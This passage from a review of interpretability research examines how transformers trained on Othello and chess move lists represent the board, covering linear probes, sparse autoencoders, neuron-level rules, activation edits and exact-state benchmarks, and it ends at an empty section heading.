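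Yuan and Søgaard also plotted a few positions and found that the vector most similar to the predicted move's vector belonged to an adjacent square. This comes closer to showing that the model represents a board, and it agrees with the geometry that Lee and colleagues measured. But the similarity could also come from learning which moves tend to follow each other, and there are too few examples to tell which explanation is right.

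### Finding the board without labels

Probes need labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. If single squares were the natural units of Othello-GPT's activations, one would expect the autoencoder to learn features such as "C4 is mine".

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT and as many on a chess network of the same design. Their two scores, coverage and reconstruction, both run from 0 to 1 and penalise misses as well as false alarms. For coverage, they found the single feature that best detected each fact about a square, then averaged those features' scores. For reconstruction, they used 1,000 labelled games to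 find features that, when active, were right about some square at least 95% of the time, then used those features to rebuild the boards of 1,000 new games.

| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

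Together, the features of the trained Othello network contain most of the board, but often no single feature reliably identifies what is on a given square. This can happen if many features respond to combinations of discs. A feature that is active only when C4, C5 and C6 are all mine is a reliable sign that C4 is mine, but it misses every other position in which C4 is mine. Karvonen and colleagues needed labels to work out which features go with which squares, and someone who had never heard of Othello would have a much harder time finding the board in the features.

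An earlier attempt, from the start of 2024, was far less successful. It used a dictionary of 1,024 features and a weaker Othello network that made illegal moves 5% of the time. Linear probes could read 180 facts about the board from this network, but individual features detected only nine of them well, all about whether a square was empty. Changes to the autoencoder later raised the count to 33. Another feature was most active when the discs from F2 to F6 were all white. This attempt looked for single features that worked alone, so its result conflicts less with the reconstruction score of 0.95 than it first appears to, and it fits the middling coverage score.

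A newer autoencoder design, presented in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), did about as well as older ones on both scores. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025), Du, Hong and colleagues trained autoencoders from ten random starting points. They consistently found features for corners and edges in the first layer, but their features for stable discs, which no later move can flip, varied from run to run.

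Layer depth matters too. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) used a 6 × 6 board and tried to match each feature to a simple rule about the game. In the first layer, 35.8% of features had a nearly perfect match, compared with 6.8% in the last. Some unmatched features may have simple descriptions that Zhang's list of candidate facts didn't include.

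### How compact the board is

Othello-GPT represents the board far more compactly than a list of positions would. If each of the four centre squares can be mine or yours and each of the other 60 can also be empty, there are 2⁴ × 3⁶⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁹, ways to fill the board. Most can't arise in play, but the number that can is still far too large to list. About 124 directions are enough to describe them all, with one for each centre square and two for each of the other 60 squares. The edits to several squares at once show that the directions also combine, so the network doesn't need a new direction for each arrangement of discs.

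The binding matrix reduces those 124 directions only a little further, to 52 × 2 = 104 numbers per position, and the square vectors show some of the board's geometry. Further compression may have been unnecessary, since 124 independent directions fit easily into a residual stream of 512 numbers. The autoencoders found many overlapping features for combinations of discs, which suggest a longer description, if anything. On present evidence, Othello-GPT's representation of the board is best described as a short list with related entries, and no known formula generates the entries from a square's row and column.

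## Othello-GPT: how the board and the legal moves are computed

The board probes and edits don't show how Othello-GPT computes the board from the list of moves, or the legal moves from the board. A person would replay the game to find the board, then look for lines of the opponent's discs that a new disc would trap. Each procedure can be written in a few lines of code.

In 2024 a group of researchers studied how the network computes the board and the legal moves. They found many independent rules, each tied to a small part of the board. Their best guess was that the network uses only these rules, which would make it a bag of heuristics. They called their report interim and said they could not rule out a single short algorithm running alongside the rules.

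Researchers usually number the network's eight layers from 0 to 7, so "layer 1" below means the second layer.

### Empty squares

Empty squares are easy to identify because, outside the centre, a square is occupied exactly when its token has appeared in the list of moves. According to *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note from the 2024 project, the vector for the latest token already marks its square as played, and attention heads in layer 0 bring in the same information about earlier moves. One head handles the previous move and another handles the move before that. The researchers assumed, without checking, that other heads cover older moves.

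Nanda and colleagues found much the same in 2023. Their probe told empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention step and 98.9% right after it. The attention heads' output for a played move also pointed nearly opposite to the probe's "empty" direction for that square, with an average similarity of −0.86 across the 60 squares, where −1 would be exactly opposite.

The network therefore uses the same procedure for all 60 squares. It copies every earlier move to the current position and marks that move's square as occupied. Evidently, the network can learn a uniform procedure when the problem is this simple.

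### A rule about A4

Ownership is harder, because discs flip. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, another note from the project, follows a single case in detail. A player has just played A4, on the left edge of the board. After layer 0, the network is undecided about C4, two squares to the right. After layer 1, it correctly has C4 as "yours". ("Yours" here means that the disc belongs to whoever has just played A4.)

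Much of this change comes from one neuron, number 421 in the MLP of layer 1. When it fires, it pushes three squares towards "yours". It seems to follow this rule:

If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

The note traces how the network checks most of these conditions:

1. Neuron 260 in layer 0 detects A4 and excites neuron 421.
2. Neuron 377 in layer 0 can also respond when a player plays A4. If it fires, it inhibits neuron 421 more strongly than neuron 260 excites it.
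3. Three attention heads in layer 0 carry information about B4 from earlier in the game. If a player has already played B4, they keep neuron 377 silent, which leaves neuron 421 free to fire.

There is presumably a similar check for C4, but the note does not trace it.

The rule makes some sense because a disc played on A4 has to trap opposing discs, and it often does so along row 4. But the rule doesn't depend on who owns B4 or C4. If A4 traps discs along column A or a diagonal instead, the discs in row 4 may keep their old owner, and the rule's prediction for them is then wrong.

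The researchers checked 50 games in which a player plays A4. In 37 of them, B4 and C4 both ended up as "yours", and the neuron fired. In six, B4 or C4 was empty, and the neuron did not fire. In the other seven, at least one of the two discs was "mine", but the neuron still fired. So both discs were "yours" in 37 of the 44 games in which the neuron fired, or 84%.

The network recovered from these mistakes in all seven games. A probe read the affected squares correctly by layer 1 in one game, by layer 3 in four games and by layer 4 in the other two.

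The 2024 team saw similar wavering across many games, with squares shifting between "mine" and "yours" over layers 0 to 4 before settling. A large number of fallible rules whose errors gradually cancel out would be expected to produce this pattern. But some of the wavering could come from the measurement, because the team used a probe trained on layer 6 to read all the earlier layers, and the network may store the board slightly differently in those layers.

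The rule also explains only part of the case that led to its discovery. Neuron 421 accounts for about 37% of the change in C4, and the A4 signal accounts for about 60% of that neuron's activity, so the rule explains 20–25% of the change. Two more neurons that push several squares near A4 towards "yours" account for about another 30% of the MLP's contribution. The note presents its larger claim, that the board is the sum of very many rules like this one, as a conjecture.

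### Carrying ownership forward

The A4 rule uses the latest move and a record of which squares are occupied. But a disc's owner may depend on a capture twenty moves earlier, so the network also needs some way to keep track of ownership across moves.

Attention probably does part of this computation. Nanda and colleagues found heads that attend to every other move, so each head covers one player's moves. Their output would indicate which player placed each disc. If these heads select moves only by alternation, they should pick out some of the wrong player's moves after a pass, when the same player moves twice in a row.

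Jim Maar studied the flips themselves for his bachelor's thesis, which he wrote up in 2025 as *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*. He described them with a family of rules, each applying when there are n "mine" discs in a given direction before a "yours" disc on a given square. Just after a move, the mover has trapped those "mine" discs, so these rules state Othello's real condition for a flip, which the A4 rule only approximates.

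*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes Maar's result as a set of global "flip" circuits that pass changes of ownership along the sequence. The paper's own account, which tries to explain each neuron by a rule about the current board, does not cover these circuits. If Maar is right, a list of such rules leaves out an important part of how the network tracks ownership.

Cao and colleagues used a different kind of test, which compares the network's internal state after two possible moves. They collected 1,000 positions where one legal move flips exactly one disc and another leaves that disc alone and is not on any line through it. They then used a probe to read the disc's owner after layer 5. The probe's log-odds of "mine" against "yours" differed between the two cases by about 14 on average, which is a factor of about a million in the odds. The result of a flip is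 therefore usually very clear by that layer, however the network computes it.

Othello-GPT also seems to compute some information at earlier positions that it uses at later ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares ordinary training with "myopic" training, in which the computation at each position is trained only to improve that position's own prediction, not later ones. The myopic network represented much less of the board, but it also predicted moves less well and trained less stably, so the difference may have other causes. In the ordinary network, information computed at earlier positions seemed to matter more as the game went on, although the measurements were noisy.

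### From the board to the legal moves

A move to an empty square is legal if, in at least one direction, the square is followed by a straight line of one or more "yours" discs and then a "mine" disc. If G1 is empty, for example, it is legal when F1 is yours and E1 is mine. The 2024 team counted 1,036 such patterns, 15 to 18 for each square.

They then looked for neurons that detect these patterns. They counted a neuron as "on" when its activation passed a threshold, and checked whether it was on when the patterns were present across 60,000 boards. They scored each neuron by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed patterns and false alarms. In the second half of the network, 610 neurons scored above 0.99 as detectors of a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all patterns. With looser criteria and an F1 threshold of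 0.9, coverage rose to 90.6%.

The team switched these detectors off to see whether the network uses them. Doing so in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities for other squares by 0.03%. The effect is specific but small, perhaps because several neurons support the same move.

Switching off the detectors in layer 7, the last layer, instead raised the move's probability by 15% on average. The team's explanation is that every legal move was equally likely in the training games, so the network does best by giving them all the same probability. The last layer may be lowering the probability of moves that would otherwise get too much.

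Other neurons respond mainly to the move number. These "clock neurons" could be useful, because a corner can't be a legal move in the first few turns but often is near the end. The team did not find out how the network uses them. It also noticed that in the middle layers, illegal moves on empty squares next to a disc score higher than other illegal moves. A legal move must be next to a disc, but that isn't sufficient, so this too looks like a heuristic.

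### A decision tree for each neuron

The 2024 team looked for patterns they already had in mind, while *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, by Aditya Singh and colleagues, fitted a decision tree to every MLP neuron. A decision tree predicts a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which depends on the previous answers. Here, each prediction could use up to four questions about what is on each square, which move came last and which discs it flipped.

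In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. The other neurons may also follow rules. A pattern with a line of n "yours" discs involves n + 2 squares, so four questions can fully check it only when n is 1 or 2. Across the whole board, 440 of the 1,036 patterns have longer lines, although these are rarer in play.

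Singh and colleagues tested the trees by replacing the well-fitted neurons, in up to seven layers, with the trees' predictions. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average values, performance fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture most of what these neurons contribute.

A more precise test asked whether a neuron works for the pattern that its tree describes. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern, and then compared positions that contained only that pattern with positions that contained only the other. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the middle of the board:

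| Effect on the move's probability | Legal by the neurons' own pattern | Legal by the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Falls below 5% of its original value | 23.9% of cases | 4.0% of cases |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own pattern, but the move's probability also fell when only the other pattern was present, on average half as much. Many of the neurons are therefore not specific to one line. The results were weaker over all 60 squares, with 5.8% of cases against 1.5% on the strictest measure.

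In about two thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability even though the neurons for the only tested pattern were off. The researchers think this is because they are missing other mechanisms, which could be attention heads, groups of neurons that work together, or rules too long for the trees. Some positions may also have contained a third pattern that made the same move legal.

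### Legal moves that appear before the board

If the network always computed the board before the moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this in 2023. After each layer, they read the board with linear probes and applied the network's final conversion step to get the moves it would predict if it stopped there. They recorded the first layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly, and the first at which the top N moves were exactly the N legal ones.

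Early in the game, the complete board mostly appears in an earlier layer than the legal moves, as expected. From around move 30, the legal moves often appear first, and this becomes more common towards the end of the game.

A network might not need the whole board, so the researchers tried two easier standards. One required only 90% of the squares to be right, and the other only the squares that make each legal move playable. Under both, the network still sometimes computed the legal moves before the board met the standard.

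Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has simpler methods for the late game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. For example, it might combine "this square is empty" with "discs surround it". The probes also become less accurate late in the game. The network may not finish computing the board because the shortcut makes that unnecessary, or it may have learned the shortcut because it computes the board poorly at that stage.

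Even early layers contain a fair amount of information about which moves are legal. If the network stopped after its first layer, its top move would be illegal 21.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for an untrained network. The rate falls to 7.9% after the fourth layer and 0.1% after the last. This gradual improvement fits a network that adds up the results of many rules better than one whose calculation produces nothing useful until the final step.

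Edits to the board still change the network's predictions late in the game, so the network does use its board. In their 2025 paper on the definition of a world model, Li and colleagues say that Othello-GPT has a world model but also uses "brittle heuristics", so the world model explains only part of its behaviour.

### How often it breaks the rules

Cao and colleagues tested whether the network's activations encode whether a move was illegal after the network has processed it. They took real games and replaced one move with an illegal one, so that the two versions differed in a single token. A linear probe on the activations after layer 5 distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that also had to identify the kind of violation (an occupied square, no discs trapped or the wrong player's turn) was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

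The network did worst on occupied squares. This is odd if it applies the rules, because a move onto an occupied square repeats an earlier token and is therefore the easiest violation to detect. But the training games contained no illegal moves, so training did not push the network to learn a clear signal for them.

Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without labels, by measuring how much the activations change from one turn to the next. The change tends to be smaller after an illegal move. When one illegal and one legal move are picked at random, the illegal one produces the smaller change 68% of the time. The figure is 76% for illegal moves to empty squares, which trap no discs, and 60% for moves to occupied squares. A move that traps no discs gives the network no flips to record, which may be why the change is small.

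According to the paper's appendix, the 7.1% figure for illegal moves at move 58 is cumulative, so it estimates the chance of at least one illegal move by then. The main text instead presents it as the probability of an illegal move at that point in the game. Spread evenly over the game, the cumulative figure would be only about 0.13% per move. A cumulative figure tends to rise as the game goes on, so the rise doesn't show that the network gets worse.

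The researchers also let the network play 1,000 games against itself, with each move sampled from the network's probabilities. About 11.5% of these games contained an illegal move. The 7.1% figure is lower, probably because it leaves out positions where a player has to pass and any that come after a game's first illegal move.

Both numbers look far worse than the 0.01% error rate from 2022, but that test looked only at the network's first choice. Suppose ten moves are legal, and the network gives each of them 9.98% and spreads the remaining 0.2% over illegal moves. Its first choice is always legal. But if it draws its moves at random, one in 500 is illegal, and the chance of at least one illegal move in 58 draws is

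1 − 0.998⁵⁸ ≈ 0.11.

So a network can have an almost perfect first choice and still break the rules in about one game in nine.

The 2024 team suggested that a bag of heuristics could explain why Othello-GPT makes errors, since a correct program would make none. The existence of errors is weak evidence for this, because the network's final step can't give any move a probability of exactly zero. Illegal moves would still get a small probability even if the network computed the legal moves perfectly. Checking whether the errors cluster on rare patterns, as the team proposed, would be more informative.

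### Whether local rules rule out a short algorithm

Othello's flanking rule, that a move must trap at least one disc, is short but produces many cases. A line of L squares has (L − 1)(L − 2) / 2 flanking patterns in each direction. The board has 18 lines of eight squares (eight rows, eight columns and two long diagonals), plus four diagonals of each shorter length.

| Squares in the line | Lines | Patterns in each direction | Total for both directions |
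|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 | 21 | 756 |
| 7 | 4 | 15 | 120 |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | 80 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 48 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 38 | | 1,036 |

The 2024 team reported the same number, 1,036. It includes 76 patterns for moves onto the four centre squares, which are never empty, so only 960 can come up in play. If the team's 75.2% is a share of all 1,036, the detectors cover about 81% of those 960.

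The count matters because a short program can produce a long list of local checks. Critics of the 2024 conclusion gave the example of an ordinary program that finds legal moves with a few nested loops. As it runs, the processor performs many small checks on particular squares, one after another. If a machine did all those checks at once, an observer would see hundreds of separate detectors and no loop.

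A transformer uses the same weights at every position in the sequence, but it doesn't have to use the same weights for every square of the board. Even an ideal solution would probably need separate neurons for A4 and A5. The pattern detectors are therefore to be expected whether the network has learned a bag of heuristics or a parallel version of the flanking rule, and they are poor evidence for either.

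Computer scientists face a similar problem with circuits, because a circuit has a fixed size and adding longer numbers requires a different one. They count a family of circuits as a single algorithm if a short program can generate all of them. Similarly, the question for Othello-GPT is whether a short program could generate its neurons. The table shows that a short program could generate the patterns, but that is a property of Othello, and the network might still detect each pattern in a different way.

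Computing the board from the moves is difficult for a different reason. Updating the board after every move would take up to 60 consecutive updates, and the network has only eight layers. It also can't spread the updates over the sequence, because a layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, at its own position or at previous ones. If the network finishes the board in layer 5 at move 20, only layers 6 and 7 can use that board at move 21, which is too late to have the new board ready by layer 5. Nanda and colleagues note that full step-by-step updating would need about as many layers as the game has moves.

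The network therefore has to compute each board partly from unfinished information about earlier ones. Applying rules that are probably right and correcting the results in later layers may be a sensible way to do that. So the absence of the obvious algorithm doesn't show that training missed a compact solution the network could have used.

But the depth limit rules out only one procedure. If each position recorded which discs its move had flipped, a later position could find the owner of any disc by looking up the last move that placed or flipped it. The flips depend on who owned the discs before the move, but a network could estimate them roughly and refine the estimates over several layers, using the same method across the whole board. Maar's flip circuits suggest a process like this, but it isn't clear how uniform they are.

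The A4 rule is better evidence for a bag of heuristics than the pattern detectors are, because it ignores who owns the discs, so it is not a case of the flanking rule, and it is sometimes wrong. The 2024 team also reported that it does not carry over to other parts of the board. If they meant only that neuron 421 ignores A5, that is expected, since any solution would need separate neurons for that square. It would matter more if the network had no matching neuron for A5, or for the corresponding squares on the other three edges. If it had a full set of these matching neurons, even its heuristics would have a short description.

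Researchers could find out by shifting, rotating and reflecting the neurons' weights around the board and looking for matches. They could then write one template for each kind of pattern, generate all the neurons from the templates and put them into the network, as Singh and colleagues did with separately fitted trees. If the network still played well, a short program would account for that part of its computation.

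A training experiment could test whether the network benefits from the regularity. Researchers would remove every game in which one particular pattern appears, such as a line of three discs on one diagonal, and train a new network on the rest. If the network learns the flanking rule in a general form, it should still recognise the missing pattern, but if it learns each pattern separately, it should fail on that one and do well on its mirror images. Lee and colleagues found that neighbouring squares have related directions in the network, so some transfer between them is possible.

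## Language models trained on chess transcripts

Othello-GPT learned to represent the board mainly from random games, and the version trained on championship games did so less accurately. Chess lets researchers test whether a network can do better with human games and more complicated rules.

A chess square can be empty or hold one of six types of piece in either colour, so it has 13 possible contents, compared with three in Othello. Bishops, rooks and queens can cross the whole board, but only if every square on the way is empty. Players can't make a move that leaves their own king under attack, or "in check". Chess is easier to follow than Othello in one respect, because most moves change only the square a piece leaves and the one it lands on.

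The legal moves in chess depend on the game's history as well as on where the pieces are and whose turn it is. For example, a player can castle, moving the king and a rook together, only if neither piece has moved. If both players open by advancing the pawn in front of their king two squares, they may still be able to castle later. If each then moves the king forward one square and back, the same pieces are on the same squares with White to move, but neither player can castle for the rest of the game. Similarly, a pawn that advances two squares past an enemy pawn can sometimes be captured "en passant", as if it had advanced only one, but only on the next move. A network has to work out these rights from the earlier moves.

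Unlike random games, human games also contain information about which moves are good and how skilled the player is. Predicting a person's next move requires some estimate of both.

### Prompting for a piece's location

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) tested, without training any probes, whether networks track the board. They trained a 12-layer transformer on up to 200,000 games in UCI notation, which writes a move as its starting square followed by its ending square, so a bishop's move from f1 to b5 is "f1b5". Each square is one token.

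With this notation, researchers can give the network a partial game followed by only the starting square of the next move, such as "f1", and have it predict where the piece on that square goes. Suppose the piece is a bishop and a pawn of the same colour is on g2. If the network predicts g1, it may have lost track of the bishop, because bishops only move diagonally. If it predicts g2, it may have lost track of the pawn.

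This test doesn't separate knowing where the pieces are from knowing where they can go. To test location alone, the researchers inserted a letter for the type of piece before a random 15% of moves during training. In the test prompts, they included only one such letter, at the end. After "N", for knight, the network should name the square of a knight that can move.

The test used 1,000 positions from games outside the training set, each 51 to 100 moves into the game, counting both players' moves. For the type of piece that the player actually moved next, the network gave a correct square every time. For other types, it was right 99.6% of the time. A network trained on only 15,000 games was right 91.3% and 89.3% of the time, respectively.

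These scores need a baseline, which the paper doesn't provide. UCI notation doesn't include the type of piece being moved, but the start and end squares are often enough to identify it. Only a knight can go from g1 to f3, for example. A network could therefore identify many pieces from their latest move, without tracking them from the start of the game.

The network made more mistakes when it had to complete a move. It chose a legal ending square 97.7% of the time for the piece the player actually moved, but 91.9% of the time for another randomly chosen piece. The table shows the errors for those other pieces, again out of 1,000 positions.

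| Type of error | 15,000 training games | 50,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The piece can't move that way | 173 | 15 | 4 |
| Another piece is in the way | 90 | 54 | 26 |
| The move leaves the king in check | 80 | 72 | 49 |

More training almost eliminated errors in how a piece moves, but helped much less with rules that depend on several squares. Rooks accounted for 17 of the last 26 obstruction errors, and the obstructed moves were longer on average than the legal ones. Check errors were also concentrated in a few situations. The network was wrong in 16 of the 33 cases where the king was in check and the prompt asked for a different piece to move, but made no check errors in the 619 cases where the king was not in check and another piece moved.

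Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the network may have "mimicked" these rules from its training games rather than learning a general procedure. The pattern of errors is consistent with this, since a general procedure for checking a path should work equally well for long and short paths. But an imperfect record of the board could also cause more errors on long paths, because more squares have to be recorded correctly. Some prompts also required moves that good players almost never make. In one, the queen's only legal move would have exposed it to capture, and the network chose an illegal square instead.

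### A 13-way probe

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for an internal representation of the board in a language model trained on chess games. He suspected that the championship version of Othello-GPT had done badly because it was trained on too few games, so he used 16 million human games from the chess website Lichess, about 120 times as many.

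He trained two transformers, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Both had a residual stream of 512 numbers, like Othello-GPT. They received games one character at a time in standard chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and learned to predict the next character.

The smaller network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. Against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, they scored 46% and 64%, counting draws as half a win. That level is rated roughly 1300 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. Memorised games can't explain these results, because Karvonen checked 100 of the games and found that by the tenth turn every one had reached a sequence of moves not found in the training data.

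For each square, he trained a linear probe to choose among the 13 possible contents, using 10,000 games for training and another 10,000 for testing.

| Network | Squares read correctly | Same probe, untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.1% | 75.0% |
| 16 layers | 99.6% | 74.7% |

The larger network closes about 98% of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect score. An untrained network is not an ideal baseline, but the notation makes it unlikely that a simple trick explains the result. "Nf3" gives the type of piece and its destination, but not its starting square. A rule that only recorded where pieces landed would leave a copy of the piece behind after nearly every move. To clear the right square, the network has to work out which knight could have reached f3.

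Karvonen followed Nanda and colleagues in labelling pieces as "mine" and "yours", but his experiment doesn't test whether the network uses this player-relative encoding. He trained one set of probes on White's turns and another on Black's. Within each set, "mine" always means the same colour, so the probes would work just as well on a network that stored pieces as black and white.

### Removing a piece

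To test whether the networks use their internal board, Karvonen edited it to remove a piece that the network was about to move. As in Nanda and colleagues' edits to Othello-GPT, he used the probe's directions, subtracting α times the direction for "my pawn on c2", for example. He made the edit at several layers without changing the list of moves. For each of 5,000 positions, he sampled five moves from the edited network and counted how many were legal on a board without the piece.

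| Network | Legal without the piece: no edit | Legal without the piece: after edit | Legal on the real board: after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

The last column is evidence that the edit changed what the network predicts for other pieces, and didn't only discourage it from moving the removed piece. In the larger network, 92.0% of moves were legal without the piece but only 85.4% were legal with it. So at least 6.6% of the moves were legal only because the piece was gone, for example because another piece moved onto its square.

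The edits are less clean than those on Othello-GPT. About 8% of the larger network's moves were illegal on the edited board, compared with about 0.1% without edits, and removing one pawn made the probe's reading of other pawns less distinct. When Karvonen searched for the best α in each position, about 98% of moves were legal, but this is an upper bound because he used the legality of the moves to choose α. He only removed pieces, so the results don't show whether one can add a piece or turn a bishop into a rook.

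In the smaller network, single-layer edits worked best at the fifth layer, where 85.5% of moves were legal. At the last layer, 42.5% were legal, about the same as with no edit, presumably because the network had already used its representation of the board. At the first layer, only 7.7% were legal, so a large edit there seems to disrupt the computation.

### Estimating the players' skill

The networks also represented player skill, which isn't part of the board state but affects which legal moves a person is likely to play. Karvonen trained a linear probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050, using activations from turns 25 to 35. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 88.6% on the smaller one, compared with about 70% on untrained networks.

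To test whether the networks use this estimate, Karvonen computed the average activations for 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players. He then added the resulting vector to the network's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the network played 5,000 games against Stockfish in each condition. In half of the conditions, the games began with 20 random moves.

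| Network and start of game | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The networks still made legal moves over 98% of the time, so the edit made them play better or worse but did not stop them from tracking the game.

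Poor play in unfamiliar positions is not good evidence that a network represents the board poorly. The larger network's score fell from 69.6% to 16.7% when games started with random moves, but adding the skill vector recovered much of the loss. Karvonen attributes the drop to random moves resembling weak play, which leads the network to predict more weak moves. His skill probe supports this explanation, classifying 99.4% of 4,000 randomly started games as low-skill.

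### Exact positions in human and random games

A probe can score well on single squares and still get many whole boards wrong. If a probe that was right on 99.6% of squares made its errors independently, it would get all 64 squares right in only 0.996⁶⁴, or about 77%, of positions. (The real figure is probably higher, because errors tend to occur together.)

*CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) uses a stricter test. Its benchmark contains 10 million Lichess games, and a network has to give the complete state of the game after every move. This state has 75 parts: the contents of the 64 squares, whose turn it is, four castling rights, two labels for en passant and four for a pair of move counters. A prediction counts as exact only if all 75 are right. Walker and Lyons train the networks directly on these states, so the benchmark tests whether an architecture can learn to track the game,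 but not whether it would do so when trained only to predict moves.

The researchers compared a transformer with three recurrent networks, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size internal state that it updates with each move, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier move. The researchers trained all four networks on human games, then tested them on 10,000 new human games and 10,000 games of random legal moves. The random games averaged 328 moves and the human games 69, so the researchers also made a version of the random games cut to the lengths of the human games.

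| Network | Parameters | Human games | Random, same lengths | Random, full length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 8 million | 74.4% | 39.1% | 8.6% |
| SLiCE | 8 million | 96.6% | 74.7% | 33.2% |
| Mamba-3 | 9 million | 98.1% | 81.6% | 33.3% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 8 million | 99.1% | 88.4% | 36.2% |
| Transformer | 37 million | 99.96% | 97.4% | 72.9% |
| SLiCE | 38 million | 99.95% | 96.6% | 73.5% |
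| Mamba-3 | 43 million | 99.99% | 99.0% | 81.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 35 million | 99.96% | 98.7% | 61.2% |

The recurrent networks have a large advantage at small sizes. At the largest size, every network is almost perfect on human games, and the transformer does better than SLiCE on random games of the same lengths. But the transformer's error rate on random games is about 65 times its rate on human games. Both kinds of game follow the same rules, and every move in the random games also occurs in the training data. A network that had learned only the rules for updating the board should do equally well on both, so the transformer must be relying partly on regularities of human play.

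About 23% of the positions in the human test games also appear in the training games, when positions are matched on piece placement, castling rights and en passant rights but not on move counters. When Walker and Lyons left these positions out, the large networks still got at least 99.93% of the rest exactly right, so they aren't merely recognising familiar positions.

In full-length random games, the large transformer's exact accuracy falls from 99.99% over the first 20 moves to 73% around move 250 and almost zero after move 400. Even after move 400, only about three of the 75 labels are wrong on average. Some of the drop may come from the unusual length of the games rather than from difficulty with the board. Gated DeltaNet, for example, gets the whole board right in 87% of positions from these games, but both counters right in only 66%.

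The large networks do better on castling rights, en passant rights and the side to move, which they get correct in 98% to 99.9% of positions. But in random games the kings and rooks soon move, so "no castling" is probably the right answer most of the time. Walker and Lyons note that targeted tests of these special rules could reveal other weaknesses.

They also examined which kinds of update the recurrent networks need. Standard SLiCE can mix numbers within small blocks of its internal state, which should help when a piece moves from one square to another. A simpler version updates each number separately, and its accuracy on the shortened random games was between 5 and 22 points lower, depending on model size. The simpler version's smaller parameter count doesn't fully explain this gap, because the standard version with 19 million parameters beat the simpler one with 27 million.

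### Asking general-purpose models for the position

Researchers have also asked general-purpose language models to read a list of moves and write out the resulting position, usually in FEN, a line of text that records where the pieces are, whose turn it is, and the castling and en passant rights. Early results were poor. *ChessGPT* (2023) reported that two baseline models produced text less than 10% similar to the correct answer.

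In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write out the board position for 10,000 Lichess games cut off after 5 to 50 moves. They argue that counting correct squares is misleading, because a nonsensical board with a missing king can still be over 98% correct. Instead, they played four random moves that were legal on GPT-4o's board and checked whether all four were also legal on the real one. All four were legal in about 60% of the shortest games and 1.5% of the longest. They note that a model that fails to write out the position might still be tracking it internally.

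Newer models do better on a somewhat easier task. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025), in *ChessQA*, gave models a position and up to 15 further moves, and asked for the resulting position. When OpenAI's GPT-5 could reason in writing first, it scored 97% on a group of 11 basic tasks, three of which are of this kind. If each task has 100 questions, it got at least 89% right on those three combined, even if all its errors were there. It still sometimes invented pieces or misread where they were.

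This test differs from Karvonen's because the model can reason in writing. With reasoning on, GPT-5 wrote about 9,100 tokens per question over the whole benchmark, which is enough to update the position one move at a time. A high score shows that the model can apply the rules this way, but not that its activations represent the board after it reads the moves.

The *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a harder task, in which models play from a list of opening moves without seeing a board or a list of legal moves. It presents four games that Sakana's Fugu system played to checkmate, three against other leading models and one against Stockfish at expert strength. Finishing such games requires tracking the position well, but Sakana chose the examples, and four games can't establish how often the system loses track.

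### How the networks might compute the board

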